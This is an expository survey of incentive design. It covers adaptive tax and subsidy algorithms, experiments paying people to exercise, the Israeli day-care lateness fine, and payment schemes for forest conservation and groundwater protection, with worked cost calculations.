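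The principal in this experiment was a benefactor trying to maximise the agents' welfare with as little subsidy as possible. The result is evidence that learned rules can target payments better, but a self-interested principal would also need to know whether its own gain exceeded the subsidy.

### Estimating costs from the agents' choices

In 2026, researchers in control theory developed methods for a principal, such as a regulator, that can tax or pay many agents to get them to choose particular quantities. In the earlier pollution example, a tax of 4 per unit would reduce the upstream firm's output from 10 to 6. The principal can also shift the tax schedule by a constant, for example by paying the firm 4 for each unit below 8 and charging it 4 for each unit above 8. The firm still produces 6 units, and it receives a payment of 8, which exactly replaces the profit it loses by producing less.

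To set the tax rate, the principal has to know how the firm's profit changes with output. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization*, estimate this from the firm's responses to different rates. Their algorithm tests random rates whenever it has too little data for the number of rounds that have passed, and otherwise uses the rate that seems best on current estimates. They assume that each agent's costs depend only on its own action, that the principal knows the general form of these costs, and that agents respond immediately and optimally.

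Regret here is the sum of squared distances from the target, so a firm that makes 7 units when the target is 6 adds 1. After t rounds, regret is of order t^(2/3) log t at best, and the average distance therefore goes to zero. But this measure leaves out payments, so it can't show whether the principal gains more than it pays.

A follow-up, *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, includes payments in the cost the principal wants to minimise and lets each agent's costs depend on what the others do. In every round, the agents play the Nash equilibrium created by the current incentives, and the assumptions ensure that there is only one. The principal has more to estimate in this case, with 286 unknown numbers per agent if marginal costs are cubic functions of ten agents' actions.

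Vasileiou and colleagues prove that the squared losses over t rounds add up to order √t · log t. Over a million rounds, that is about 14,000, ignoring constants. Because squaring shrinks losses below 1, the unsquared losses could still total up to about 118,000, or an average of 0.12 a round. The same rate holds when agents respond to a slightly distorted version of the incentive. The distortion would bias ordinary estimates, so the principal repeats each test offer three times and compares the responses.

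Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, allow actions to have lasting effects, as when several countries add to a shared stock of pollution. At the start of each of many seasons, the principal announces its taxes and subsidies for every period, and the agents respond with equilibrium plans for the whole season. The principal knows how actions change the shared state but has to learn the agents' preferences, which take a quadratic form. Its random tests become smaller over time.

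With full information, the principal can set taxes that exactly cover the subsidies. While the principal is still learning, it may run a surplus or a deficit, but the average imbalance goes to zero, as does the average loss compared with a fully informed principal. This works only if the principal can collect taxes, which limited liability would rule out.

All three papers assume that agents don't consider how their responses will affect later incentives. A farsighted firm could get a higher subsidy later by responding less to the test rates, which is the ratchet effect again.

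## Field experiments on paying people to change repeated behaviour, 2000 to 2026

In the 2011 model of changing preferences, a few early payments can change an agent's behaviour permanently if the agent comes to like the target action. Exercise is convenient for testing this in people because gyms record every visit, many people want to go more often than they do, and employers and insurers, who bear some of the cost of poor health, have a reason to pay.

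### Does the change outlast the payment?

Charness and Gneezy (2009), in *Incentives to Exercise*, ran two experiments with students whose university fees already covered the gym. In the first, at the University of Chicago, they divided 120 students into three equal groups. One group received no money for exercising. The second received $25 for visiting the gym once, and the third received the same $25 plus $100 for eight more visits over the next four weeks. In the seven weeks after the payments ended, the third group averaged 1.24 visits a week, up from 0.60 before the experiment. The second group's average rose only from 0.70 to 0.76, and the unpaid group's fell slightly.

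In the second experiment, at the University of California, San Diego, all 156 students who completed the study received $175, but some had to visit the gym once during a month and others eight times. The eight-visit group's average rose from 0.52 visits a week to 1.46 over the following 13 weeks, while the other groups' averages rose by less than 0.3. Since the payments were equal, the extra income can't explain the difference.

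In both experiments, the whole effect came from students who had been going to the gym less than once a week. In Chicago, these students made about one more visit a week after the eight paid visits, while regulars did not change. This fits the model, because someone who has rarely tried an action has the most to learn about it. A single paid visit had little effect, so the main obstacle was not the trouble of finding the gym for the first time.

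Acland and Levy (2014), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, repeated the experiment at Berkeley with people who did not exercise regularly. Both groups received $25 for one visit, and the treatment group could then earn $100 by going twice a week for four weeks. Of the 54 people in the treatment group, 43 did so. Over the next eight weeks, the treatment group averaged 0.19 more visits a week than the 57 people in the control group. After the winter break, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

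On these figures, the $100 offer cost about $80 per person and produced 5.8 extra visits during the paid month, or about $14 per visit. Including the 1.5 extra visits over the next eight weeks lowers the cost to about $11 per visit. This small lasting effect is doubtful, because März (2019) showed in *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”* that Acland and Levy misreported some of their statistical estimates, and that the correct ones do not confirm that a habit formed.

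Acland and Levy also asked people to predict how often they would go. Predictions made before the paid month were 2.5 to 5.5 times actual attendance, and those made after it were still two to four times too high. A principal that asks agents how they will behave can therefore get the wrong answer even if the agents are honest.

*Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise* (Royer, Stehr and Sydnor, 2012) describes the largest of these experiments with a workforce, which studied 1,000 employees at the headquarters of a large American company. The treatment group received $10 for each visit to the company gym, up to three times a week, for four weeks. The share who went at least once a week rose from about 20 per cent to 40 per cent. Over the following two months, people who had received only this offer kept about 17 per cent of the increase, and after that they did not clearly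 differ from the control group. Again, the effect lasted only among people who had not been members of the gym. Three or four per cent more of them were still using it during the rest of the year.

| Experiment | What people had to do | Extra visits a week after payment | Period measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charness and Gneezy, Chicago | Eight visits for $100 | 0.58 | 7 weeks |
| Charness and Gneezy, San Diego | Eight visits as a condition of taking part | 0.69 | 13 weeks |
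| Acland and Levy | Eight visits for $100 | 0.19, disputed | 8 weeks |
| Royer and colleagues, payment only | Any number of visits, at $10 each | 0.11 | 9 weeks |

The first three rows compare the group with a group that had to go only once, and the last row compares it with people who received no offer.

When the four weeks ended, Royer and colleagues let about half of the paid employees stake their own money on a pledge not to go more than 14 days without visiting the gym over the next eight weeks. Anyone who broke the pledge lost the money to charity. Only 12 per cent accepted, staking an average of $58. During those eight weeks, the share of everyone offered the pledge who went to the gym in a given week was 9 percentage points above the control group's, compared with 3 points for the group with payment alone. The 6-point gap is plausible because someone who otherwise never exercised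 could keep the pledge by going every second week, and 12 per cent of people doing so would raise weekly attendance by 6 points.

The effect also outlasted the pledges. In the published version of the study, Royer and colleagues still detected it several years later. The 2011 model cannot account for such pledges, because a myopic agent would never risk money to control its later choices. The pledges appeal to employers because the employees supply the money.

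Smaller payments can change behaviour for a few weeks. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021) compared 54 four-week programmes among 61,293 members of an American gym chain. According to CBS News, points worth about $0.22 a visit, together with planning and reminders, raised attendance by 9 per cent. A programme that added about $0.09 for returning after a missed workout raised attendance by 27 per cent.

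Only about four of the 54 programmes (8 per cent) had a measurable effect after they ended, and chance alone could produce two or three significant results even if none of them worked. But Milkman and colleagues did find some lasting effect among the programmes that had worked during the four weeks, about as large in proportion as in earlier research. Impartial judges could not predict which programmes would work best, so a principal choosing among them would have to experiment, as in a bandit problem.

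The results for other behaviour and longer payments are mixed. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) found in *Digital Addiction* that temporary payments for using social media less had lasting effects, and that people gave little thought to how their present use would affect their later habits. *The impact of financial incentives on physical activity for employees*, a systematic review of six studies, found no consistent pattern after payments ended. The most encouraging result was that paying $10 a gym visit for eight weeks instead of four raised the long-term share of people using the gym by 3.6 percentage points among earlier non-members and 9.3 points among members. The gain among members does not fit the idea that only beginners form habits.

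Most of these experiments are too short to show whether a change is permanent. In San Diego, weekly attendance fell by an average of 0.01 visits each week during the follow-up. This decline was not statistically significant, but at that rate the gain would disappear after about 120 weeks. *Physical activity*, in the Ventura Breeze, reports a ten-week follow-up in Milkman and colleagues' study. If a principal needs two years of changed behaviour to recover its payment, ten weeks of follow-up can't show whether the change will last long enough.

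### A fine that increased lateness

In the 2011 model, payments affect preferences only by changing what the agent tries. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) found a case where money seems to have changed preferences directly. When parents at Israeli day-care centres collected their children late, a teacher had to stay with the children. Gneezy and Rustichini counted late arrivals for four weeks. Some of the centres then charged a fine for each late arrival over the next twelve weeks, and parents at those centres came late more often.

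A fine for lateness gives parents the same financial reason to be punctual as an equal payment for punctuality, so lateness should have fallen if their other motives had stayed the same. The usual explanation for why it didn't is that parents had felt obliged to be on time, and the fine turned staying late into a service they could buy. Suppose guilt makes being late as unpleasant for a parent as losing 15 shekels. If a fine removes that guilt, a fine of 10 shekels makes being late less unpleasant than before, while a fine of 20 makes it more unpleasant and would still reduce lateness. If the centre then drops the fine and the guilt does not return, the parent has neither guilt nor a fine to discourage lateness.

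The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the result. In remarks quoted by Econlib, he complained that no one had checked the research assistant's records and that he had not been allowed to talk to the teachers.

In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) recorded each family's lateness in a new experiment and had Rubinstein telephone the managers. Six centres introduced a 10-shekel fine and four did not. Lateness again rose at the centres with fines. It rose further when they dropped the fine, as the example with guilt would predict, although the study covered only three weeks after that. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before. The evidence is still limited because there were only ten centres, and Gneezy and Rustichini acknowledge that their standard statistical tests are not strictly valid for such data.

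The 2011 model could explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, since parents might have got used to coming later. But it can't explain why lateness rose initially, because making an action more expensive never makes a myopic agent with given preferences choose it more often. A day-care centre could still profit from the fine, by selling extra childcare rather than preventing lateness, if a late child cost it less than 10 shekels in teachers' time.

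The gym experiments contain little evidence that payments have the same effect as this fine. Acland and Levy gave people vouchers that paid between $1 and $7 for each visit in a particular week. Even $1 raised attendance by about 0.6 visits that week, and $7 raised it by about 2.4. In San Diego, the regular gym-goers who had to make eight visits went slightly less afterwards, while regulars in the control group went slightly more. The requirement may have weakened their own motivation, but it applied to only 11 regulars and the difference was barely significant.

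People who rarely exercise have little motivation to lose, whereas most parents were already arriving on time without payment. A principal therefore takes a greater risk by attaching money to something agents already do out of obligation.

### Paying people who would have changed anyway

A payment can change many people's behaviour and still cost too much if most of the money goes to people who would have acted the same way without it. Additionality is the share of the paid-for behaviour that would not have happened without the payment. Suppose 60 of 100 people would comply unpaid, and the principal must pay 1 to everyone who complies. If the payment gets all 100 to comply, the principal pays 100 for 40 changes, or 2.5 each; if it gets only 80 to comply, the principal pays 80 for 20 changes, or 4 each.

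The factor of 2.5 is the same as for hidden effort that raises the chance of success from 0.6 to 1. Here the principal can see who complies, but not who would have complied without payment.

The cost rises further if the other 40 people need different payments to comply. Suppose 20 of them need 1 and 20 need 3. A payment of 1 brings compliance to 80 people and costs 80. A payment of 3 brings it to 100 people and costs 300, so the last 20 changes cost an extra 220, or 11 each. If each change saves the principal 8, it gains 80 from the lower payment and only 20 from the higher one. It should therefore pay 1, although paying 3 to each of the last 20 people would be worthwhile if it could identify them.

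Royer and colleagues found that at least 70 per cent of the extra visits to the company gym were new exercise, and the rest replaced exercise elsewhere. Replacement was most common among non-members who already exercised as much as they wanted, for whom it made up 74 per cent of the increase. After also subtracting visits that employees would have made to the company gym anyway, they concluded that only about 35 per cent of the money bought new exercise. At $10 a visit, each visit that was new exercise therefore cost about $29.

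The scheme cost $57 per employee. Royer and colleagues valued a day's absence at $160 and calculated that the scheme would pay for itself if it prevented about one day of absence a year for every three employees. They did not measure whether it prevented that much. An employer could make the scheme more likely to pay for itself by paying only people who did not already exercise, but might find it hard to justify this to employees who did.

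### Forests and groundwater

A payment can be profitable even if it changes few recipients' behaviour, provided each change is valuable enough. *Cash for Carbon* (Jayachandran and colleagues, 2017) tested this in Uganda. In 60 villages chosen at random from 121, forest owners could receive 70,000 Ugandan shillings (about $28) a year for each hectare of forest they left standing. Over two years, tree cover fell by 4.2 per cent in those villages and by 9.1 per cent in the others.

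Most of the forest would therefore have survived without payment. If the programme had paid for every hectare left standing and achieved the same results, it would have paid for 95.8 hectares out of every 100 to save 4.9, or about 20 for each one saved. Two years of payments would have come to about $1,100 per hectare saved. It actually paid for less land because many owners did not enrol. Jayachandran and colleagues estimated that the benefit of delaying the carbon dioxide emissions was 2.4 times the programme's cost. They found no evidence that owners had cut down trees on nearby land instead.

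The estimate does not depend on a lasting change in the owners' preferences. Even if an owner fells the trees as soon as the payments stop, the carbon has stayed out of the atmosphere for two years. But the benefit goes to everyone affected by climate change, so the programme is worthwhile for a government or charity that cares about them all, but may not be for a principal that counts only its own savings.

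The Ugandan owners received a fixed offer, whereas the Danish waterworks and farmers whose bargains fell short of Coase's prediction negotiated individually. Abildtrup, Jensen and Dubgaard (2012) studied those negotiations without a randomised experiment, so they can't tell how much of the shortfall came from missing information.

Not knowing the other side's costs can prevent a deal that would benefit both. Suppose a change in farming would save a waterworks 8 and cost the farmer either 3 or 7, with equal probability, and the waterworks doesn't know which. Both could gain from a deal in either case. If the waterworks offers 7, the farmer always accepts and the waterworks gains 1. If it offers 3, the farmer accepts half the time and the waterworks gains 5, or 2.5 on average. The waterworks does better by offering 3, so half of the possible deals fail. Raising the offer the year after a refusal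 would not solve this if farmers are farsighted, because a farmer with the lower cost could refuse 3 to get the higher offer later (the ratchet effect).
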